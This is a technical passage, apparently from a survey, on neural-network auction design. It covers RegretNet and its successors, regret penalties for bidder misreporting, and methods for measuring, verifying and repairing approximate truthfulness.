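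### Independent values

For independent values, too, it is possible to prove that AMAs sometimes miss the optimum, even with one item. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and bidder 2's has the distribution of the *higher* of two such draws. The virtual values are

$$\varphi_1(v) = 2v - 1, \qquad \varphi_2(v) = \tfrac32 v - \frac{1}{2v}.$$

The optimal auction sells to bidder 1 when $v_1 > \tfrac12$ and

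$$v_1 > \tfrac12 + \tfrac34 v_2 - \frac{1}{4 v_2}.$$

This border is curved. Any auction that earns the optimal revenue must make the same allocation almost everywhere, which no AMA does. But an AMA can come very close by replacing the curve with a straight line between its end points. With weights of 1 and 1.183, a boost of 0.5 for keeping the item and a boost of $-0.183$ for selling it to bidder 2, it earns about 0.0002 less than the optimal 0.511.

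For several items with independent uniform values, the evidence against AMAs comes from training runs. Wang and colleagues compared AMenuNet with GemNet, whose menus can depend on the rivals' bids in any way. They fixed the other bidders' values and mapped what bidder 1 receives at each combination of its own values.

In the auction with two bidders and two items, bidder 2 values the items at 0 and 0.6. The maps for AMenuNet and GemNet differ most where bidder 1 values item 1 little and item 2 highly. AMenuNet sells bidder 1 nothing in a large part of this region, while GemNet sells bidder 1 an item. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited expressiveness of AMAs.

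But AMAs can sell there. The VCG auction, which is an AMA, sells item 2 to bidder 1 whenever bidder 1 values it above 0.6. AMenuNet's menu was also long enough, since it had 2,048 candidates and there are only nine deterministic allocations. A more likely structural reason is that each candidate has a single boost for all possible bids. A boost large enough to produce a sale in this region also changes allocations and payments elsewhere, and the total effect on revenue may be negative. A general menu can lower one price for one set of rival bids and leave the rest unchanged. However, the map would look the same if training had stopped at a poor AMA.

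The other comparison has three bidders and three items, and bidders 2 and 3 value every item at 0.2. When bidder 1 values item 1 above 0.5 and item 3 above 0.2, AMenuNet also gives bidder 1 item 2, even if bidder 1 values item 2 at zero. GemNet avoids this, and its map closely resembles that of the Straight-Jacket Auction, which is optimal for a single buyer.

The optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found for values on $[c, c+1]$ sometimes gives an item to a bidder who values it less than a rival does, because bundling increases what the winner pays, so such an allocation is not always a mistake. Wang and colleagues' better evidence is that GemNet, which is also exactly truthful, earned more than AMenuNet in both auctions. This proves that the AMAs AMenuNet found are not optimal. Proving the same of every AMA would require showing that none can earn as much as GemNet did.

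## Unrestricted networks trained with a penalty for gains from lying

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues published in 2019, uses one neural network to compute the allocation from the bids and another to compute the payments. Only a penalty during training discourages rules that reward lying. An affine maximizer, by contrast, derives both its allocation and its payments from one set of scores, which keeps it truthful but rules out many other auctions.

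### RegretNet's two networks

Both are ordinary feed-forward networks. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a smooth S-shaped function. With $n$ additive bidders and $m$ items, the input is the table of $nm$ bids. Two hidden layers of 100 nodes each were enough for small auctions, and the largest auction, with five bidders and ten items, used five.

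For each item $j$, the allocation network outputs a score $s_{ij}$ for every bidder $i$ and one more for a dummy bidder, who represents the item going unsold. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} e^{s_{kj}}} .$$

If two bidders have scores of 2 and 1 and the dummy has 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Whatever the scores, the real bidders' probabilities add up to less than 1, so the auction never oversells an item.

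The payment network outputs a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who then pays that fraction of the reported value of its allocation:

$$p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_{j=1}^m z_{ij}\, b_{ij}.$$

If the first bidder bids 0.8 and its fraction is 0.7, it pays 0.373 on average. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than its allocation is worth to it. The seller can also guarantee this in every draw of the lottery by charging the bidder 0.56 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

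Unit-demand bidders need a second limit, because each bidder's own probabilities must also add up to at most 1. The network therefore produces two sets of scores, normalises one item by item and the other bidder by bidder, and uses the smaller result. Dütting and colleagues proved that this can produce every allocation within the two limits. A similar version handles bidders whose value for a bundle differs from the sum of its items' values, but it needs a bid for every bundle and so suits only a few items.

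This design does not guarantee that truthful bidding is a bidder's best strategy. To offer one item to one bidder at a fixed price of 1/2, the network must lower the payment fraction as the bid rises, from 0.833 at a bid of 0.6 to 0.625 at a bid of 0.8. If it outputs 0.63 at 0.8, the bidder pays 0.504 and could save 0.004 by bidding 0.6 instead. In a truthful auction, the allocation rule determines a bidder's payments, up to an amount that its own bid can't affect. RegretNet learns the allocation and payment rules separately, and a mismatch between them lets a bidder gain by lying.

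### Expected regret

To measure that gain, Dütting and colleagues use each bidder's *expected regret*, the gain from its best lie averaged over the distribution of values:

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(w) = \mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\max_{v_i'}\; u_i^w\big(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})\big) - u_i^w\big(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})\big)\right].$$

Regret is never negative, because the truth is one of the possible reports. If every value profile can occur and all bidders have zero expected regret, the auction is truthful, except perhaps on a set of profiles with total probability zero. The definition replaces infinitely many inequalities with $n$ numbers, one for each bidder.

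Suppose two bidders have values uniform on $[0,1]$ and compete for one item in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. If both bid their true values, the higher bidder could gain almost the difference between the two values by bidding just above its rival instead, while the other bidder can't gain anything. Expected regret is therefore 1/6 for each bidder. With truthful bids, this auction would earn 2/3, far more than the 5/12 of Myerson's optimal auction, so optimising revenue without a regret penalty would favour it.

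In training, an average over $L$ sampled profiles replaces the expectation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) = \frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left[\max_{v_i'}\; u_i^w\big(v_i^{(\ell)}; (v_i', v_{-i}^{(\ell)})\big) - u_i^w\big(v_i^{(\ell)}; v^{(\ell)}\big)\right].$$

The task is to maximise average revenue subject to $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) = 0$ for every bidder.

### The training loop

RegretNet handles the constraint with the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds two penalties to the loss:

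$$C(w) = -\,\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w)^2 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is a price per unit of bidder $i$'s regret, and training raises it whenever regret remains:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho\, \widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w).$$

When both multipliers equal $\lambda$, the pay-your-bid auction has a loss of $-\tfrac23 + \tfrac{\lambda}{3} + \tfrac{\rho}{36}$, and Myerson's auction has a loss of $-\tfrac{5}{12}$. With $\rho = 1$, the pay-your-bid auction has the lower loss as long as $\lambda$ is below 2/3. Each update adds 1/6 to $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ starts at zero, the two losses are equal after four updates and Myerson's is lower after the fifth. A seller could instead fix a very large penalty from the start, but that tends to cause numerical problems.

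One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 value profiles.
2. For each bidder in each profile, hold the network and the other bids fixed and take 25 gradient steps that change the bidder's report so as to raise its utility.
3. Compute regret at the lies found, and adjust the parameters of both networks to lower $C$ as if those lies were fixed.
4. After every 100 batches, update the multipliers. After every two passes through the data, also raise $\rho$.

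The third step can treat the lies as fixed if they are the best ones for the bidders. At a maximum, a small change in the lie has no first-order effect on the bidder's utility, so the derivative of regret comes only from the change in the auction. The program also stores the lies and starts from them the next time it uses the same batch.

The full schedule is 80 passes over 640,000 profiles, which takes 400,000 network updates and, for each bidder, 1.28 billion gradient steps to search for lies. Dütting and colleagues also tried comparing 100 random lies per profile instead of searching by gradient. For small auctions, this gave similar results and cut training time by three quarters, to under two hours. With ten items it left more regret, because 100 random points cover very little of a ten-dimensional space.

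### Why this is harder than training an affine maximizer

A training step for an AMA computes scores and payments, then adjusts the parameters to raise revenue. Each RegretNet step has to search for the most profitable lie for every bidder and profile, and the loss penalises the gains it finds. If the search misses the best lie, the penalty is too small. The loss can then fall either because bidders gain less from lying or because profitable lies have become harder to find.

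The designer also has to choose the penalty's initial strength and how fast it grows, as well as the step size and number of steps for the search. An AMA or RochetNet menu is truthful whatever its parameters, but RegretNet never meets the constraint exactly, so some regret remains in the finished auction. The search found regret below 0.001 in the small tests of 2019 and below 0.005 with five bidders and ten items, though it may have missed some gains from lying.

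### What the freedom buys

A feed-forward network with enough nodes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. RegretNet can therefore, in principle, come close to any auction, using steep slopes to approximate jumps in the auction's rules. It can represent curved borders between winning and losing bids, which a deterministic AMA can't. Duan and colleagues, whose AMenuNet learns AMAs, accept that methods like RegretNet generally earn more.

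The main evidence that training makes use of this freedom comes from auctions with known solutions. Besides the additive buyer with two uniform items, Dütting and colleagues tested four cases with one buyer and two items:

| Buyer | Values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | uniform on $[4,16]$ and $[4,7]$ | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Additive | uniform on the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0.388 | 0.392 |
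| Unit-demand | both uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand | both uniform on $[2,3]$ | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Measured regret was below 0.001 in all four cases. The maps of what the buyer receives at each pair of values follow the optimal borders closely, with some blur. In the last case, RegretNet approximated the optimal menu, Pavlov's, which includes a coin toss between the items, even though menus are not built into the network.

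All of these cases have a single buyer, for whom RochetNet is faster and exactly truthful. RegretNet is mainly meant for auctions with several bidders, but in 2019 hardly any optimal auctions were known for comparison. Okada and Mikami's solution now allows this comparison for two bidders and two items.

### From the sample to new bidders

A network could do well on its training profiles and badly on new ones. Dütting and colleagues proved a *generalisation bound* that limits this gap. With high probability, and for all parameter settings at once, expected revenue is at least the sample revenue minus an error term, and average expected regret is at most the sample regret plus an error term. Both error terms grow with the depth and size of the networks and shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of training profiles.

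The guarantee is very weak for networks of realistic size. With three bidders, ten items and five layers of 100 nodes, the two networks have about 91,000 parameters. For 640,000 profiles, the main error term then exceeds 3, ignoring constants. But regret can't exceed 1 anyway, because the theorem assumes that no bidder values all the items together at more than 1. The theorem explains why more data help, but the low regret on fresh test profiles is much better evidence about any particular network.

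Even with unlimited data, the bound would have four limitations. It assumes that the sample regret is calculated from the best lie at every profile, but training uses only the lies its search has found. It limits only the average regret, so an average of 0.001 could mean that one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.1 by lying. It also assumes that future bidders resemble the sampled ones, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find an auction with high revenue.

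A companion theorem covers the version with random lies if the rules don't change too abruptly as a bid changes. But the error from using only $Q$ random lies shrinks roughly as $Q^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of items, so with ten items, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many lies.

### Networks that treat bidders and items alike

RegretNet takes the bids as a list input with separate weights for each position, so the outcome may change if two bidders swap places, even when the seller has no reason to distinguish them. Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, measured this effect by trying every order of the bidders and items in each bid profile. With four bidders and five items, the difference between the highest and lowest revenue from the same bids was mostly between 3.8% and 15% of the estimated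 optimum. With six bidders and ten items, the bidders would cut the seller's revenue by more than 8% if they could coordinate on the worst order for the seller.

When the value distribution is symmetric across bidders and across items, some optimal auction is too. We can construct one from any optimal auction by relabelling the bidders and items at random, running the auction, and translating the outcome back. Average revenue stays the same, and the new auction no longer depends on the original labels. It is still truthful because a lie that gains nothing under any labelling gains nothing on average.

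EquivariantNet, the network that Rahme and colleagues built, searches only among symmetric auctions. Each of its layers turns a table with entries $x_{ij}$ into a new one by combining every entry with the totals of its row, its column and the whole table:

$$y_{ij} = \sigma\Big(a\,x_{ij} + b \sum_{k} x_{ik} + c \sum_{k} x_{kj} + d \sum_{k,l} x_{kl} + e\Big).$$

The same few weights apply at every position, so reordering the input only reorders the output. The method is otherwise the same as RegretNet's, including the penalty and the search for lies.

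Building symmetry into the network reduces the data it needs. When both networks were trained on only 20 profiles of two bidders and two items, EquivariantNet's losses on new profiles were similar to its training losses, while RegretNet fitted the 20 profiles but did badly on new ones. EquivariantNet's number of weights also doesn't depend on the size of the auction. A network trained on one bidder and five items worked well for two to ten items, but it did not generalize to different numbers of bidders. With plenty of data, EquivariantNet earned about as much as RegretNet, as expected, since RegretNet was already close to the known optima.

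### A second network that looks for the lies

The penalty schedule has five settings: the initial values of $\lambda$ and $\rho$, the size of each increase in $\rho$, and how often each of the two changes. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) showed that results are sensitive to these settings. In the 2019 experiments, $\rho$ rose by 50 at a time in the auction with one bidder and two items, and by 0.25 in the auction with five bidders and ten items. When Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg used the small auction's settings for the large one, revenue fell from 6.749 to 4.768, which was less than the revenue from the same settings with only three bidders.

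Their replacement, ALGNet, rests on a result for a single buyer, which they attribute to Noam Nisan. Suppose an auction has expected revenue $P$ and expected regret $R$. Then an exactly truthful auction exists that earns at least

$$\left(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}\right)^2 .$$

To construct it, the seller lets the buyer choose from a menu of everything the buyer could have obtained with any report, with all prices cut by a share $\varepsilon$. Suppose a buyer would have paid $p$ when honest and could have gained at most $r$ by lying. Switching to an option with a lower original price $p'$ reduces the buyer's discount by $\varepsilon(p - p')$, so the buyer switches only if this loss is at most $r$. Therefore $p' \ge p - r/\varepsilon$, and average revenue is at least $(1-\varepsilon)(P - R/\varepsilon)$. The best discount is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{R/P}$, which gives the formula.

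This makes it possible to rank auctions that differ in both revenue and regret. An auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 guarantees a truthful auction that earns 0.746, while an auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 guarantees one that earns 0.81, so the second is better by this standard.

ALGNet's auctioneer network minimises $-(\sqrt P - \sqrt R) + R$, where the last term slightly increases the penalty on regret. Without that term, one unit of regret weighs as much as $\sqrt{P/R}$ units of revenue, which is 10 when regret is 1% of revenue and 100 when it is 0.01%. The penalty per unit of regret therefore rises automatically as regret falls, so the schedule is unnecessary.

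With several bidders, the loss is only a heuristic. A discount could lead two bidders to choose the same item, and Rahme and colleagues call the existence of a similar conversion for this case a major open problem, though there is one for the weaker Bayesian condition.

ALGNet also replaces the separate search at every profile with a second network, the misreporter. It takes a value profile as input and outputs a lie for each bidder, and training adjusts it to raise the bidders' utilities in the current auction. Similar profiles should have similar best lies, so what the misreporter learns from one helps with others. Training alternates between several updates of the misreporter and one of the auctioneer. *Auction Learning as a Two Player Game*, from the ICLR Blog Track, points out that those repeated updates are still an inner loop that requires a lot of computation. The setup resembles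 the generative adversarial networks used to make images, but it is not a zero-sum game, because only the auctioneer's objective includes revenue.

ALGNet's improvement over RegretNet is that it is easier to use. With three bidders and ten items, ALGNet's revenue was 5.562 and RegretNet's was 5.541, a difference smaller than the variation between ALGNet's runs.

### Attention layers and a regret budget

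ALGNet's loss fixes the exchange rate between revenue and regret. A seller may prefer to state how much regret is acceptable. RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, introduced, takes such a *regret budget* $R_{\max}$ as an input, expressed as a share of revenue. Its loss contains a single multiplier $\gamma$ on total regret, which changes after each update of the network:

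$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \gamma + \eta\left[\log\frac{\text{regret}}{\text{revenue}} - \log R_{\max}\right]\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. $\gamma$ rises by $0.69\,\eta$ when regret is twice the budget and falls by the same amount when regret is half the budget. Training starts with a loose budget and tightens it gradually, because a tight budget at the start can trap the network in an auction with no regret and little revenue. The same settings worked in all the experiments, whereas RegretNet's schedule had needed tuning for each one.

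RegretFormer also changes the network. It gives every bid in the table a vector of features. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, then update each vector using the other bids by the same bidder and the other bids for the same item, with weights that depend on the bids. The network then averages over rows and columns to compute allocations and payments. Like EquivariantNet, it ignores the order of bidders and items and accepts auctions of any size. If the items or bidders really differ, the designer can add a code for each position. The network has more parameters and takes longer to train.

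Even a small budget has a large effect on revenue. With a budget of 0.1%, Ivanov and colleagues trained RegretNet for the additive buyer with two uniform items and measured revenue of 0.572 with regret of 0.0007. The best truthful menu earns 0.549, so the excess revenue was more than 30 times the regret. This is consistent with Nisan's result, which, read in reverse, implies that an auction with regret of 0.0007 could earn up to 0.589 here.

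Tightening the regret budget can reduce RegretNet's revenue below that of separate Myerson auctions, which have no regret. With three bidders and ten items, cutting the budget to 0.01% lowered RegretNet's revenue from 5.59 to 5.02, compared with 5.31 for the Myerson auctions. RegretFormer still earned 5.745. But *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more thorough search for profitable lies in auctions of this size found over 70 times the reported regret in RegretFormer and three times in ALGNet, while RegretNet's regret was about as reported.

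### Work since 2025

That re-measurement, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, tests existing networks instead of proposing a new one. Several recent papers adapt RegretNet to particular markets. BundleNet, from *Optimal Auction Design in the Joint Advertising* (2025), is for advertising in which two bidders jointly determine the bid for a bundle. It defines regret for the bundle so that driving it to zero also removes each bidder's incentive to lie. JEANet, from *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025), extends joint advertising to cases where advertisers affect one another's results. Like the 2019 RegretNet, both build individual rationality into the architecture and rely on the regret term for truthfulness.

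*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses RegretNet for a single item and allows regret of at most 0.0001. After training, it discards the payment network and evaluates only the allocation network. With one item, payments that make truthful bidding optimal follow from any allocation rule in which a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, and the paper can check the network for violations of this condition and repair them.

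Other recent work tries to explain what a trained network does, since nobody can read an auction's rules from tens of thousands of weights. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied CITransNet, a 2022 transformer that also uses public information about bidders and items. For each bidder–item pair, they rewrote 64 numbers from inside the network as a combination of at most 32 features, chosen from a dictionary of 512. They then switched off, halved or doubled one feature at a time and checked whether revenue or another outcome moved in the predicted direction. They also searched again for the best lies after each change, to see which features affect the incentive to misreport. They present the method as a complement to guarantees of truthfulness, which neither CITransNet nor RegretNet has.

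## How far approximate truthfulness can be measured and trusted

Affine maximizers are provably truthful, whereas the truthfulness of a RegretNet auction is only measured. A typical measured expected regret is 0.001 for values between 0 and 1. If the measurement is right, a bidder who knew every rival bid and always picked the best lie would gain an average of 0.001 per auction. This average doesn't limit how much a bidder with particular values could gain, how far that bidder would stray from the truth, or how much revenue the seller would lose.

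### Rare large gains

Suppose one bidder type in a thousand can gain 0.5 by lying and no other type can gain anything. Expected regret is then 0.0005, well within the usual target. But bidders know their own values, so a bidder of that type can expect to gain 0.5.

A stricter standard, *ε-DSIC*, rules this out. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (2019) defines it to mean that no bidder can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by any misreport, at any value profile. The auction in the example meets this standard only for $\varepsilon \ge 0.5$.

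Tests on sampled profiles can also miss rare gains. If a share $q$ of all profiles allow large gains, a test on $N$ random profiles misses all of them with probability $(1-q)^N$. With $N = 10{,}000$, a test will almost certainly catch a problem that affects one profile in a thousand, but it has a 90% chance of missing one that affects one profile in 100,000. In their 2025 survey, Curry and colleagues warn that learned auctions may have very large violations of this kind.

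Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, studied how many bid profiles an outsider must try to test whether an auction is truthful without seeing its rules. They assume that a single number describes each bidder, as in a one-item auction. With $n$ bidders and only two possible bids each, finding a single violation can take on the order of $2^n$ trials, about a billion for 30 bidders. Telling a truthful rule from one that would need changes at a share $\delta$ or more of all profiles to become truthful is much easier. It takes roughly $n/\delta$ trials, or a few thousand for 30 bidders and $\delta = 1\%$.

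### Lies the search misses

Measured regret at the tested profiles is a lower bound on the true regret there. A bidder could use any lie that the search finds, but the search may stop at a local optimum and miss a more profitable lie. How tight the bound is therefore depends on the search.

The usual search for profitable misreports starts from several random reports and improves each by gradient steps. You et al. found no common standard for the settings. RegretNet's evaluation uses 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, ALGNet's uses 300 of each, and RegretFormer's uses one starting point and 1,000 steps. You et al. tested all three networks with each other's settings on auctions with three bidders and ten items. RegretFormer's measured regret was 0.005 with its own settings, 0.011 with RegretNet's and 0.144 with ALGNet's. ALGNet's settings gave a higher figure than RegretNet's with fewer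 starting points but steps a hundred times smaller, so step size mattered more here than the number of starting points.

Measured regret also depends on the number of steps. With 300 starting points, ALGNet's measured regret in the same auction rose from 0.00014 after 100 steps to 0.0047 after 2,000. A search thorough enough for the measured regret to level off took 217 hours with five bidders and ten items.

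You et al. propose a search that needs less computation. It begins by testing 1,000 possible bids for each item in turn, while the bidder reports its other values honestly. Ten items require 10,000 trials per bidder and profile, whereas trying every combination would require $10^{30}$. The largest gain from any of these single-item lies is a lower bound on regret. The sum of the largest gains for each item is often close to the true regret, but it can be too high or too low. In the auction with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound for ALGNet was 0.0022, which proves that the original regret figure of 0.0016 was too low.

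The gradient search then starts from the best single-item lies, separately and combined. For ten items this gives only 11 starting points, though RegretFormer needed 240 more, chosen partly at random. In the auction that had taken 217 hours, the new method found the same regret, about 0.005, in 1.2 hours. In small auctions, where an exhaustive search over the grid was possible, the new method's results matched that search to within 0.00001.

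The largest relative correction was for a RegretFormer network with two bidders and two items, trained with a regret budget of 0.01% of revenue. Its original evaluation found regret of 0.00004, and the new search found 0.018, over 450 times as much. The new figures are still lower bounds, so a better search could raise them again.

### Small gains from large lies

Even an exact figure for regret does not show how bidders will behave. Suppose one buyer has a value uniform on $[0,1]$ and gets the item for any report $b \ge 0.5$, at the price

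$$0.5 + 0.01\,(b - 0.5).$$

An honest buyer with value $v \ge 0.5$ pays $0.01(v - 0.5)$ more than it would by reporting exactly 0.5. Regret therefore never exceeds 0.005, and its average is

$$\int_{0.5}^{1} 0.01\,(v - 0.5)\,dv = 0.00125 .$$

Yet every buyer whose value is above 0.5 does best to report exactly 0.5. A buyer with a value of 1 saves 0.005 this way. Honest reports would bring the seller 0.25125, but the buyers' best reports bring only 0.25, so computing revenue from honest reports overstates it by 0.00125.

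Milionis and Pires measure how far an auction is from truthful by counting wrong entries, regardless of the size of the gains. This auction is far from truthful by their measure, because the seller would have to change the outcome for about half of all reports to make it truthful.

Lying also distorts the bids a seller might use to train the next auction. Half the bids in this auction would be exactly 0.5, a value honest buyers almost never bid, so the seller would be training on the wrong distribution. In an auction with several bidders, expected regret is averaged over rivals' honest bids, so it may be a poor measure of the gain from lying once rivals stop bidding honestly.

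In this example, the seller loses exactly what the buyer gains, but the seller can lose far more. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the auction works as follows:

| Report | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the item with probability 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | the item for certain | 0.901 |

A buyer with a value of 1 gains $1 - 0.901 = 0.099$ by reporting honestly and $0.2 - 0.10 = 0.100$ by reporting 0.5. The buyer has a value of 1 half the time, so expected regret is only 0.0005. Average revenue is 0.5005 if the buyer always reports honestly, but it falls to 0.10 if the buyer misreports to gain the extra 0.001.

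Low regret therefore doesn't show that the revenue from honest bids is close to what the seller would actually collect, or to what a truthful auction could earn. Jiang and colleagues compute certified upper bounds on the revenue of any truthful, individually rational auction, and a seller can compare the revenue from honest bids with a bound of this kind.

### Exact regret at a given profile

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the gradient search with *mixed-integer programming*, which optimises an objective under linear constraints when some unknowns must be whole numbers. The objective here is the bidder's utility. The unknowns are the bidder's report and the output of every node in the network, while the bidder's true values and the rivals' bids are constants.

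This works if the network consists of straight pieces. A common type of node, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $x = \max\{0, z\}$. If $z$ always lies between known limits $\ell < 0$ and $h > 0$, a single yes-or-no unknown $\delta$ and four inequalities describe the node exactly:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le h\,\delta, \qquad x \le z - \ell\,(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

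The constraints force $x = z$ if $\delta = 1$ and $x = 0$ if $\delta = 0$. The solver splits the problem into cases by the values of the $\delta$s, and drops a group of cases once it has shown that none contains a better lie than the best one so far. When it finishes, it has found the best lie at that profile.

RegretNet needs several changes before it fits this format:

- Curry and colleagues use ReLUs inside the network and replace the S-shaped function that sets the payment fraction with a similar one made of straight pieces.
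- They replace the softmax with the *sparsemax*, which picks the valid set of probabilities closest to the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, become 1, 0 and 0.
- RegretNet's payment is a fraction of the reported value of the allocation, so it multiplies unknowns together. One version keeps this rule and needs a slower type of program. The other outputs the payment directly, and a training penalty discourages it from charging honest bidders more than their allocation is worth to them.

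The version with direct payments was unstable in training, so Curry and colleagues trained it to imitate an ordinary RegretNet. The trained version overcharged honest bidders at about 5% of profiles, by at most 0.0083. They also trained the network to favour nodes that stay on one side of zero for all inputs, because such nodes don't need a $\delta$. For one buyer and two items, this cut the average solution time from 26 seconds to 7.

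The table shows results for uniform values on $[0,1]$, with this last change included. Regret in the two-bidder auctions is for the first bidder.

| Auction | Payment rule | Regret found by gradient search | Exact regret | Seconds per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer, 2 items | fraction of reported value | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1 buyer, 2 items | direct | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | fraction of reported value | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
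| 2 bidders, 2 items | direct | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

In all their tests of these two auctions, the gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the exact regret, even with 1,000 steps. The search's estimate and the exact regret come from different random profiles, but the estimate was always lower. With two bidders, regret was about 0.1 at a few profiles, many times the average. The most profitable misreports were often far from the true values, as in the example with the uniform buyer. This was also true of many in one single-buyer network, although the largest gain among them was only 0.014.

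These networks had higher regret and lower revenue than the original RegretNets, and Curry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new architecture or the tuning was responsible.

Adding items makes the method slow. With two bidders, the average time per profile rose from about 5 seconds for two items to 161 seconds for three. At that rate, 1,000 profiles take 45 hours. Adding bidders slows it less, because each program searches for only one bidder's lie. The largest auction in these tests had three bidders and three items, while the larger RegretNet experiments had ten items. Curry and colleagues call their solution method relatively naive and expect that techniques for verifying image classifiers would speed it up.

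An exact result covers every possible lie, but only at the profile tested. If tests at 1,000 random profiles find no large gain from lying, such gains could still exist at up to about 0.3% of all profiles, with 95% confidence. To cover all profiles at once, the program would have to treat the true values as unknowns too. The bidder's utility would then contain products of unknown values and unknown probabilities, which makes the problem much harder.

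### Checking every profile of a one-item auction

By Myerson's theorem, a deterministic one-item auction can be made truthful if raising a winning bid never makes it lose, so checking the allocation rule is enough. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer use this to verify deterministic auctions for correlated bidders over all bids between 0 and 1.

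Their program treats every bid as an unknown. For a bidder $i$ and another possible outcome $j$ (a rival wins or the item goes unsold), it maximises

$$b_i' - b_i$$

subject to the conditions that $i$ wins with bid $b_i$ and that $j$ happens when $i$ raises its bid to $b_i' \ge b_i$ while the other bids stay the same. If the maximum is zero or no such bids exist, raising a bid never turns a win for $i$ into outcome $j$. A complete check takes $n^2$ programs, or 25 for five bidders.

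The study's main networks have only two hidden layers of 20 nodes, because larger ones take too long to verify. They learn to imitate a rule that sells to the bidder with the highest "marginal profit", a version of Myerson's virtual value for correlated bidders. That rule usually isn't truthful, but its violations tend to be fine details that a network this small smooths over. With two bidders, the first training run passed the check on nearly all the distributions. With three to five bidders, at least six of ten runs passed on every distribution.

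If a network fails the check, the solver has found bids at which raising a winning bid makes it lose. Further training can penalise the network at these bids. If violations remain, the auction can correct them each time it runs. It computes the highest bid at which the bidder selected by the network would lose, given the others' bids. That bidder then wins only by bidding above this cutoff and pays at least the cutoff. On two distributions designed to be difficult, this correction was necessary for revenue close to the upper bound.

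Guo and colleagues also applied the check to a RegretNet variant with two hidden layers of 50 nodes. Verifying each of ten five-bidder auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes. All the variant's auctions passed without repair, but those with five bidders earned on average 2.8% less than an upper bound on revenue. A second-price auction with a good reserve price earned 2.4% less than the bound, and the study's own networks earned 0.9% less. RegretNet might have done better with longer training, since it had the same number of training steps as the study's networks.

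The methods described so far differ in which true values and which lies they cover:

| Method | Result | True values covered | Lies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, including that of You and colleagues | lower bound on regret | sampled profiles | those the search finds |
| Integer programming at fixed profiles (Curry and colleagues) | exact regret | sampled profiles | all |
| Integer programming over all bids (Guo and colleagues) | exact truthfulness for one item | all | all |
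| Affine maximizers and single-buyer menus | exact truthfulness by construction | all | all |

### Repairing an auction after training

With a single buyer, a small discount turns low regret into exact truthfulness. In the example with values of 0.5 and 1, cutting both prices by 0.13% is enough. The discount saves more on the expensive option, so the buyer with a value of 1 now prefers it, and the seller earns 0.4998 instead of 0.10. This is Nisan's conversion, which also underlies ALGNet's loss. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) proves that if values are at most 1 and the buyer can never gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying, a discount of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ leaves revenue of at least $(1 - \sqrt\varepsilon)(P - \sqrt\varepsilon)$, where $P$ is the original revenue.

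With several bidders, general conversions exist only for *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC), under which honesty only has to be best on average when the other bidders are honest. Formally, an auction is BIC if

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i; (b_i, v_{-i}))\big] \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_i .$$

If values are correlated, the average uses the distribution of the others' values given $v_i$.

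Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on $[0,1]$, and the higher report wins one item and pays half of that report. Against an honest rival, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $b$ wins with probability $b$ and gains $b(v - b/2)$ on average, which is largest at $b = v$, so the auction is exactly BIC. But if the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the first bidder pays 0.4 by reporting honestly and could pay about 0.1 by reporting just above 0.2. Expected regret, which is calculated as if each bidder knew the rival's bid, is 1/8 for each bidder. An exactly BIC auction can therefore have over a hundred times the regret that a RegretNet designer would accept.

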